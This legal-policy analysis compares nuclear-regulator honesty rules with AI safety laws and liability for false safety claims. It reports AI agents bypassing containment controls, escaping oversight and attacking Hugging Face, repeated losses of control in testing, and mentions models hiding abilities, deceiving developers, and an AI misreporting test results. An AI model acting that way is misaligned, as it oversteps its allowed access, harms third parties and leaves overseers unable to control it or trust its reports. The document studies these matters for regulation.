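The EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, contains two relevant fines. Article 99 allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that assess high-risk systems. (For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.)

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026.

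Like the accuracy rule, and unlike the American laws, these provisions explicitly cover incomplete information and protect a regulator's ability to get answers. Their main limit is that they apply only to replies to official requests. Neither covers a misleading safety claim on a provider's website, though the provider could be fined if it repeated the claim to the Commission.

| | NRC accuracy rule | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 101 |
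|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Licensees and applicants | Frontier developers; only large ones for statements about their frameworks | Providers of general-purpose models |
| Which statements | Anything given to the NRC | Statements to anyone about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework | Replies to the Commission's requests |
| Omissions | Covered if they make information materially incomplete | Covered if they make a statement misleading | Incomplete replies covered |
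| State of mind | Irrelevant to whether there is a violation | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | Intent or negligence |
| Duty to correct or volunteer information | Two working days to report significant information the company has identified | No general duty to correct a statement; separate duty to report certain incidents | No general duty to correct a reply; separate duty to report serious incidents for the riskiest models |
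| Records | Required records must be accurate | Must keep unredacted versions of redacted documents for five years | Must keep technical documentation up to date |
| Enforcer | NRC | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $372,240 per violation per day, or loss of the licence | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation is higher than the NRC's, but the NRC can fine a company for each day a violation continues and can revoke its licence. Neither American AI law requires developers to hold a licence, so no regulator can respond to a lie by revoking one.

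### Could federal law replace the state laws?

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An order like this can lead to lawsuits, but it can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to override the state law with a federal one (pre-emption), or a court would have to strike it down.

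Members of Congress from both parties have proposed pre-empting state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte and several colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would create one set of federal rules on how developers assess catastrophic risks, report incidents, disclose information and undergo independent audits. The largest developers would have the heaviest duties.

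Independent audits would fill a gap in SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't require it to hire any. An auditor with access to the test logs could have found the missing 40 hours in the example above. But the bill would do more to weaken honesty than to protect it if it displaced the state bans on false statements without adding a federal ban.

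After its AI agents attacked another company in July, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The change would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It concerns what developers do more than what they tell the public.

### Did OpenAI break its own frameworks?

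In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a nonprofit watchdog called the Midas Project made the first public allegation under the law. It accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes both sides' positions.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main internal system for classifying severe risks, required special safeguards for models with "high" cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, treated the model as high risk as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. The Midas Project argued that this classification made the safeguards mandatory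 and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the safety report had clarified it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, although the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

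This was mainly an accusation that OpenAI broke its promises, which SB 53 treats separately from lying about them. But OpenAI also told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If the framework did require the safeguards, a statement like that could also violate the ban on false statements. OpenAI would then argue that its reading was sincere and reasonable, and the ambiguity would help it. This is awkward because OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, and it means that a developer that drafts its framework loosely gets more room to claim compliance later.

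In July, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, made a different complaint to Fortune (2026). They thought a model OpenAI was using internally had met the framework's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards before development can continue. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this. In September, OpenAI rated a model it released, GPT-6 Astra, as critical, but that doesn't show whether the earlier model should have had the same rating.

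The Midas Project's September complaint is simpler to check. In May, OpenAI had published a second document to meet SB 53's requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets risk tiers for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company promised to place each new model in a tier from one to three for each danger. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project counted at least three violations during the year.

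OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document shows how its practices match legal requirements. OpenAI had published assessments of these models under the Preparedness Framework.

That answer is reasonable for cyber offence, where the two systems overlap. It is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that danger. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it appears to have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to publish a summary of the results. This complaint is stronger than the one in February because it doesn't depend on how one reads an ambiguous phrase.

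Johnston also told Forlini that this approach is limited because developers choose their own rules and the law only makes them follow those rules. An NRC licensee can't choose its own rules, since the agency writes the regulations and approves the licence conditions. A developer worried about liability under SB 53 could lawfully promise less, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

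### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. California opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, according to the Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued the company on 16 November.

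The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. The state also alleges that OpenAI in fact failed to follow its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

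The two claims would need different evidence. Whether oversight was constant is a question of fact, which investigators could check against monitoring logs, much as they can check a fire-watch log against door records. Whether an environment was secure enough is partly an engineering judgement, and OpenAI could argue that, before the attack, its staff honestly believed it was.

The complaint's title page cites a public nuisance statute and the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It doesn't cite SB 53. The state may have left it out because it can win under the Unfair Competition Law by showing that a claim was likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove intent, deal with SB 53's good-faith exception, or connect the claim to a catastrophe on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Another possible reason is that the Unfair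 Competition Law treats a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, so the state could in principle use it to bring in SB 53 as well.

The drawback is that each penalty is small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It would take 200 violations, each charged to both defendants, to reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be trivial if the court counts each misleading statement as one violation, but very large if it counts each customer who saw the statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and asks for court orders to stop them, which might matter more than the money.

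The suit also shows how much a developer can leave undisclosed. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. SB 53 contains no general duty to publish such incidents, and a late amendment listed by the California Assembly narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Leaving the other incidents undisclosed would break the ban on false statements only if the omission made one of OpenAI's statements misleading, such as a claim that losses of control were rare.

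The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An NRC licensee that left material facts out of an answer to the agency would violate the accuracy rule by that omission alone.

In its account of the attack, published on 26 August, before the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. It also said the incident had not affected OpenAI's services or its customers' data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets on its platform.

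### Suits by other states

Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had brought a similar case in June.

The states mainly charge that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, especially to parents. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. As evidence of deception, the states cite the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also refer to the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

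SB 53 doesn't cover most of these claims, because a chatbot that harms one user at a time doesn't fit the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Consumer law handles them better, but it is less suited to a false statement that a developer makes privately to a safety regulator, since no customer has seen it.

None of these proceedings is known to have led to a penalty. The state suits are at an early stage, and Forlini's September article on the alleged SB 53 violations gives the maximum fine but doesn't mention any fine being imposed. When Nolan asked about the first allegation in February, the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The companies are the defendants in the state suits against OpenAI, and other laws determine whether employees responsible for a false safety claim could also be liable.

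## Can people who work at AI companies be held personally responsible?

Current AI safety laws penalise companies, not the people who work for them. SB 53 penalises the developer for a false statement, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and the EU AI Act fines the providers of general-purpose models. An employee who lies about a safety test may still break an older, more general law, but each of those older laws leaves out many of the lies that matter for safety.

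The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* at least mentions individuals, since a "person" who trains a model can be one, but only large developers can owe the penalties for false statements. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement naming three contacts, whose only role is to receive questions from the government. If the statement contains false information, the developer can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the error, but the contacts owe nothing.

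### Which general laws cover employees?

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can break into at least 10 of 40 practice computer systems. A new model breaks into 14, but an evaluator who wants the release to go ahead records 4. A colleague copies that number into the safety report, an executive approves the release, and the company publishes the report.

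If the company also sends the figure to a federal agency, the evaluator may have committed a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001, provided she acted willfully and the figure was material. The law applies even if nobody was required to send the figure, so it probably covers voluntary reviews too. In August 2026, the White House shared the outline of a voluntary AI security framework with several technology companies (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Section 1001 generally doesn't cover a report that the company only posts on its website or sends to a state.

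A related law, 18 U.S.C. 1519, makes it a crime to falsify a record in order to obstruct or influence a federal matter. It could cover the evaluator's test log even if the log never left the company, but prosecutors would have to show that she had a federal matter in mind. That could be hard to prove, because most evaluators who falsify a result are probably thinking about the release date instead.

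Securities law applies if the false figure misleads investors. Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, bans materially false statements in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in private start-ups. The SEC must show that the defendant meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only someone with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it. That would usually be the company or a senior executive, though the SEC can also charge people who knowingly or recklessly helped.

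The rule doesn't cover safety claims that a reasonable investor wouldn't care about. It also doesn't cover pure silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission breaks the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company said misleading.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which exposes people at the company to two more kinds of personal liability. One comes from certifying its quarterly and annual reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The certification covers what those reports say about safety, but only to the signer's knowledge, and it does not cover the separate safety report for each model.

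The other kind is stricter and concerns the registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue every director and everyone who signed the document if it contained a materially false statement. To avoid liability, each of them has to show that they investigated reasonably and believed what it said. The company is liable even for honest mistakes, as under the NRC's accuracy rule, and has almost no defence. Section 11 also makes the company's leaders liable for negligence, which neither NRC rule does.

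The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can obtain an order against an individual without proving that the person knew about the deception. Under the test in *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), an appeals court decision that other courts have followed, the FTC need only show that the person took part in the deception or had authority to control it. To make the person pay, the FTC must also show that the person knew about the deception, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or was aware that fraud was highly probable and deliberately avoided the facts. The manager who deletes a test report unopened could be held liable under this test, although she might not violate the NRC's misconduct rule.

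The FTC has limited power to make violators pay. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency can't obtain refunds under the power it used most often to sue in federal court, and a first deceptive claim usually carries no fine. The claim must also be likely to mislead consumers about something that affects their choices, which excludes a private answer to a regulator. California's Unfair Competition Law works similarly. State courts have held executives personally liable under it for practices they took part in and controlled, as in *People v. Toomey* (1984), but California's suit over the Hugging Face attack names only OpenAI's two corporate entities.

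Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison, but it covers only schemes to obtain money or property. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a lie that induces someone to sign a contract can be fraud even if the liar didn't mean to cause them a financial loss. Suppose a bank buys access to the model because the developer assured it that the model had stayed below the break-in threshold. An executive who gave that assurance knowing the true figure was higher could be guilty, even if the model serves the bank well. If no deal depended on the figure, prosecutors would struggle to identify anyone defrauded of money or property.

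### Charges over claims about AI

Prosecutors have charged founders over false claims about AI, but the known cases concern what the technology could do or how much the company earned.

The clearest example is Nate, a shopping app. On 9 April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York and the SEC brought parallel cases against its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, 2025). According to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*, the company had raised $40 million on the premise that AI completed its customers' purchases. Prosecutors allege that call centre workers in the Philippines completed them by hand and that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" (Inside Retail, *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*). The indictment charges him with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud (Debevoise,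 *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing*, 2025).

In another case, prosecutors charged Michael Brackett, founder of the technology company Centricity. They allege that he persuaded a victim to invest $500,000 by sending a falsified customer list with inflated revenue figures (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Founder Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up Charged With Fraud*). The press release calls Centricity an AI start-up, but the alleged lie had little to do with AI.

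No prosecutor or regulator is known to have charged an individual over a false claim about the safety of an advanced AI model. The closest case involves Cruise, a self-driving car company. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, but the agreement did not include any individuals.

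The lack of cases may be partly because safety claims are harder to check than Nate's automation rate. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants (prompts written to get around its safeguards). Checking that claim requires the prompts and scoring rules, which developers typically keep private. There may also be no investor or customer who lost money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues, by analogy with penalties for false environmental claims, that a company could be liable for misleading conduct if it adopts an AI policy and doesn't carry it out. That theory could help in cases against companies, but it doesn't identify which employee did the misleading.

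Fraud law is also an awkward way to punish people for lying about safety. Prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, with misleading the US aviation regulator about flight-control software that later contributed to two fatal crashes. To prove wire fraud, they had to argue that he had cheated the airlines that bought the aircraft. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers had portrayed him as a scapegoat, and any evaluator charged over a whole company's safety report could use the same defence.

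### What have people proposed?

The most direct attempt to make AI developers swear to their safety practices was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that originally required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, objected that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, answered that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He was right about the law, but legislators removed the provision in August, and the governor vetoed the bill the next month.

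The law firm Kelley Kronenberg warns clients in other states that California already requires executives to certify compliance personally, with criminal liability if they get it wrong. The firm probably means the state's privacy regulations, which require an executive to attest to information about the company's privacy risk assessments under penalty of perjury. Those regulations concern personal data and wouldn't cover the evaluator's break-in test.

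Most of the proposals from 2026 would punish people for harm or recklessness instead of for lying:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Supporters argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, Roll Call reported.
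- Senator Bernie Sanders wants prosecutors to charge AI chief executives "when their products break the law", as Sanders (2026) put it in a social media post. He has also proposed 20-year prison sentences for people who go ahead with developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*.
- The economist Dean Baker argues for using existing criminal law, including state prosecutions for negligence. Baker (2026), in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, doubts that the current administration would regulate AI well and thinks prosecution is simpler.
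- Tsetis (2026), in *Giorgos Tsetis*, a commentary in Fortune, calls for personal legal consequences for executives who knowingly put the public at risk.

Tsetis's test is the closest to the NRC's misconduct rule, because it depends on what a person knew. But it covers an executive who knowingly takes a risk and is honest about it, whereas the NRC's rule covers one who lies about a model's testing, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

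Safety groups have mostly asked for measures other than personal liability. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute set out its minimum demands: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026). It mentioned whistleblower protections as a worthwhile addition, but did not mention personal liability. Senate negotiators were then discussing a duty on companies to show that they take reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026). The groups' priorities make sense, because until standards exist, it is hard to punish someone for lying about complying with them.

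### Whom would a rule like 50.5 cover?

If a legislature copied the NRC's misconduct rule and applied it to AI developers, their staff and their contractors, the rule would affect each person in the break-in example differently.

| Person | Would the rule apply? | Closest existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who wrote 4 instead of 14 | Yes, even if the log never left the company | Section 1001, if the figure went to a federal agency |
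| Author of the safety report | Only if she knew the 4 was false | Rule 10b-5, for helping to mislead investors |
| Executive who approved the release | Only if he knew | An FTC order, if he had authority over a claim that misled consumers |
| Outside tester who knowingly reported a false result | Yes | California's auditor law from 2029, if the test counts as an audit |

The evaluator is the easiest person to hold responsible, as technicians are at nuclear plants. An executive who had only insisted that the release couldn't be delayed again would not be held responsible.

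The evaluator's case could still be less clear than a skipped fire patrol. She might say that 4 is the honest total because she counted only the break-ins the model achieved without hints. A written test procedure would settle the question. If the procedure requires her to count every break-in and she knows it, she has knowingly broken a company procedure, which can count as deliberate misconduct under the NRC's rule. Without a procedure, investigators would have to argue about her judgement.

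If an AI system runs a test and misreports the result, and nobody notices, no person has knowingly given false information. A rule like 50.5 would not apply to anyone in that case, so only a duty on the company would help.

Outside testers would face this risk with less protection than employees. According to the California Assembly, late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower provisions. If a developer pressed a tester to soften a finding, she could be penalized for giving in or lose the contract for refusing, and SB 53 would not protect her if she reported the pressure.

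### Barring someone from an unlicensed industry

An NRC ban works because nuclear plant operators need a licence and won't risk losing it by employing someone the agency has banned. AI developers need no such licence. New York's act comes close to requiring one, because from January 2027 no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the act doesn't let the state reject a statement because of who works at the company.

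California will regulate outside AI auditors somewhat as a bar regulates lawyers. Under AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, only auditors on a public register may conduct an audit of the AI controls that state law requires, starting in 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the law, keep their evidence for ten years, and report whether the company has followed its own safety standards where the audit covers them. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

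The register has two weaknesses as a substitute for a ban. First, an auditor can be a firm, so removing the firm doesn't stop the employee who wrote a false report from joining another firm. The same problem led the NRC to write its misconduct rule. Second, the state must give an auditor a reasonable chance to "cure or contest" the removal. A chance to cure makes sense for a missing document but is odd for a deliberate lie. The law also may not cover the outside tester in the example, because it applies to audits of a company's controls, and a test of what a model can do is arguably not such an audit.

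Supporters and opponents disagreed mainly about timing. Citizen Portal reported that Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared the auditors to financial auditors and called the bill "a good first step". The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, arguing that no objective standards yet exist for judging an AI auditor's work. BSA, a software industry group, made a similar objection to SB 813, a companion law under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new models. The objection has some merit, because a regulator can hardly remove an auditor for bad work without agreed standards for judging it. However, fabricating a test result is misconduct under any standard.

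For a developer's own staff, one model is an FTC order that still applies when the person changes employer. In 2022 the FTC accused Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, of security failures that exposed the data of about 2.5 million people, and of misleading customers about its security. The settlement also bound the chief executive, James Cory Rellas. If he runs another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must give it a proper security programme. Unlike a ban, a similar order would let an executive who misled the public about model testing keep working, but could require them to have outside experts check the tests at any future employer.

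Other bans already cover parts of the industry. Courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as directors or officers of public companies. This now matters at Anthropic but wouldn't affect an evaluator. Federal agencies can exclude individuals from government contracts, usually for up to three years, which would matter most at developers that sell to the government.

A legislature could also bar a person only from preparing or approving the safety documents that the law requires, instead of from the whole industry. This would be fairer to an evaluator, who could still write software for a living. But it would be easier to evade, since a company could keep her on the testing team and put someone else's name on the report.

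## Which parts of the nuclear rules could work for AI?

Most parts of the nuclear rules could work for AI, and several don't need a licensing system. A legislature could soon require accurate test records, punish employees and contractors who knowingly falsify them, and give developers credit for prompt corrections. A duty of accuracy that applies regardless of fault is harder to copy, because it needs a regulator that can tell which errors matter.

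### What others have borrowed from nuclear regulation

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern weapons and treaties, but a newer group covers domestic safety regulation. Its proposals include a single outside oversight body, nuclear-style rules on who pays for a disaster, and "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its risks stay below set limits. Hatz's account of this group doesn't mention rules against false statements, but most of the proposals would need them. For example, a regulator can't tell whether a risk is below the limit if the test results are false.

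Critics of the analogy, whom Hatz also summarises, point out that AI has many uses, software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast. Some of these differences matter little for honesty rules. Private companies also run most American nuclear plants, and comparing a test report with the test log doesn't require detecting hidden software. Disagreement about risk and the speed of change are bigger problems because they make it harder to say which facts are material and to write test requirements that stay useful.

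AI developers also hold no licence that a regulator could revoke. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval regulation, under which a developer would need the government's permission before going ahead with a powerful model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) discusses licences for developing and deploying models, but says they are justified only for the highest-risk activities and may be too burdensome for the systems of that time.

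A duty of accuracy can exist without a licence, as it does for reactor designers under Part 53, though a licence would make the penalties much stronger. Lawmakers could apply such a duty to the safety documents that large AI developers already have to file.

### Duties on the company

The NRC's accuracy rule is strict enough to cover innocent mistakes, but it is tolerable because the agency can choose not to act on them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, which is sensible for claims on a website.

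A stricter rule would suit documents that go only to the government. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, so outside researchers cannot check them for errors.

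Omissions are harder to regulate because a company has to know what a complete report would contain. Nuclear licensees can usually look to detailed reporting requirements. New York's original act barred developers from knowingly making misleading "omissions" in documents produced under it, according to the National Law Review. The amended act drops both "knowingly" and "omissions", so it covers careless falsehoods that the first version didn't, but it covers a missing fact only if leaving it out makes a statement misleading. New York's new AI office could fix much of this gap by specifying what a test report must include, since the New York State Senate's text of the act allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements.

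Required records would be the most useful feature to copy. Nuclear plants have to keep test records because regulations and licence conditions prescribe the tests. SB 53 and RAISE prescribe hardly any tests, but a legislature could require a log of every test that a safety report relies on. This would take developers little work, since test software can record each run automatically. Investigators could use the log to check whether a test was run, as they can use card reader records to check whether a worker entered a pump room, provided the people whose work it records can't edit it.

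New York's duty to report dangers improves on the nuclear rule. The NRC's two-day deadline starts only once a company has recognised a danger. New York's 72-hour deadline can start as soon as the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident.

But both states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most parts of the definition require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A test showing that a model could help make a weapon doesn't count. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have injured anyone, so an escape like the one that led to it would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The best rule would combine New York's trigger with the NRC's broader scope,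 which covers anything with significant implications for public safety.

### People, contractors and corrections

A legislature could copy the misconduct rule almost word for word, but it would also need investigators who can question witnesses under oath and understand test logs. State attorneys general can issue subpoenas, but they need expertise to use them well.

The misconduct rule also works best where companies have detailed procedures, because an employee who knowingly breaks one can be liable. AI evaluators have to improvise more than plant technicians do, because each new model may have abilities that the old tests don't measure. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, warns against rewarding "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures". A reasonable compromise would be to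 let evaluators choose their tests but set rules for how they record them.

AI rules could easily cover contractors. The NRC holds licensees responsible for their contractors' acts and can punish a supplier's employees for deliberate lies. An AI testing firm knows what its results are for, so it could hardly say it didn't expect to be held responsible for them. But its staff would need whistleblower protection, which SB 53 doesn't give contractors. Even among a developer's own employees, the act's whistleblower section covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, though others can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

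AI regulators could adopt the NRC's practice of giving credit for corrections just by clearly promising to do so. SB 53 ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court might be lenient with a developer that corrected its report, but the developer can't count on it. Under the NRC's policy, companies know in advance what to expect.

One part of that policy would be especially useful for AI. According to the text attached to Wright's vote, the NRC normally doesn't cite a company if its submission was accurate when made, new information or technology later proved it wrong, and the company then corrected it. Researchers often discover abilities in a model months after its release. A developer shouldn't be punished for failing to foresee a new prompting technique, but it should have to update its report.

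### A report that leaves out 40 failed runs

Suppose a large developer tests how well a new model can help make a biological weapon. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards if the model succeeds in at least 30% of test runs. The developer publishes a report and sends it to a regulator, stating that it tested the model "with full elicitation" and that the model succeeded in 24 of 100 runs. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example with better prompts, extra tools or repeated attempts.

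In fact, the test software crashed in 40 of the runs before the model could answer, and the report counts these as failures by the model. The model succeeded in 24 of the 60 runs that worked, or 40%, which is well above the threshold. The evaluator who wrote up the results and the engineer who maintained the test system knew about the crashes, but the manager who approved the report didn't.

If Congress extended copies of the two nuclear rules to AI developers, the company would be in violation of the copy of 50.9, even though the manager was honest. A reasonable reviewer should consider the crashes, because they determine whether the model needs extra safeguards. If the true figure would have led the regulator to investigate much further, this would be at least a level III violation under the NRC's grading.

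Under the copy of 50.5, the evaluator is liable because she gave her employer results she knew were materially incomplete. The engineer's case is closer. He wrote nothing false, but the eCFR text also covers an intentional omission that a person knows will put the company in violation or break its procedures. He is liable if he knew that a procedure required him to report crashes, or if he read the draft and realised that his silence would let a false report reach the regulator, but not if he knew only that the software had crashed.

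SB 53 applies because its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons. The developer would argue that the manager acted in good faith, but this defence would probably fail, because the evaluator knew and courts usually treat a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job. The developer could owe up to $1 million for the false statement and up to another $1 million for releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required. Neither the evaluator nor the engineer would owe anything.

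The RAISE Act's ban has the same wording, so the result in New York should be the same from January 2027, except that penalties for repeat violations can be higher.

The results change with who knew:

| Who knew about the crashes | Copy of 50.9 (company) | Copy of 50.5 (individuals) | SB 53 and RAISE (company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the software logged crashes as wrong answers | Violation | Nobody is liable | Exempt if the developer's checks were reasonable |
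| Only the engineer, who assumed the evaluator had seen the log | Violation | Nobody, unless he knew that a procedure required him to report crashes | Uncertain |
| The evaluator, the engineer and the manager | Violation, more severe | Evaluator and manager; engineer as before | Violation |
| The evaluator and engineer knew, and the manager suspected but avoided the log | Violation, more severe | Evaluator; manager only if a judge infers that she knew | Violation |

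The first row shows what a strict rule adds. The developer might owe nothing for the false figure under SB 53, but the copy of 50.9 would at least let the regulator require the developer to fix the software and check earlier reports for the same fault.

Suppose instead that nobody knew about the crashes when the developer sent the report, and the developer finds them the next morning and sends a correction. Under the NRC's approach, the regulator would normally take no action if it had neither used the first report nor asked about it. If the regulator finds the error first, some action is likely even after a correction. If the developer finds the error but does not correct the report, the NRC would treat the original mistake more seriously, and it could add a separate violation if the developer had recognised the information as significant.

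SB 53 allows a developer to amend an incident report but has no similar provision for test results. A developer that repeats the 24% figure after learning it was wrong could no longer claim good faith. A court would have to decide whether leaving the report online counts as repeating the figure.

Correction doesn't help the evaluator in the original example, because she had already lied to her employer. A regulator could still reasonably give her a lighter sanction if she came forward herself.

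### Objections to copying the rules

Many claims about AI safety are judgements, and the North Anna exception protects an honest opinion based on competent work. For example, there is no agreed standard for how much effort counts as "full elicitation", so it is hard to contradict an evaluator who sincerely thinks 20 prompts are enough. But whether 40 runs crashed is a fact, and a rule can require developers to publish the facts behind their judgements so that other experts can disagree with them. If a developer's staff sincerely hold low standards, such a rule can't do much, and only rules on testing itself would solve the problem.

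Developers can also rewrite their frameworks, for example by raising the threshold from 30% to 50%. A rule on accuracy would still cover the false 24%, because the number of crashed runs doesn't depend on the framework, but the rule wouldn't stop the developer from openly promising less. A regulator could partly address this by setting minimum contents for frameworks and judging each test by the version in force when it began.

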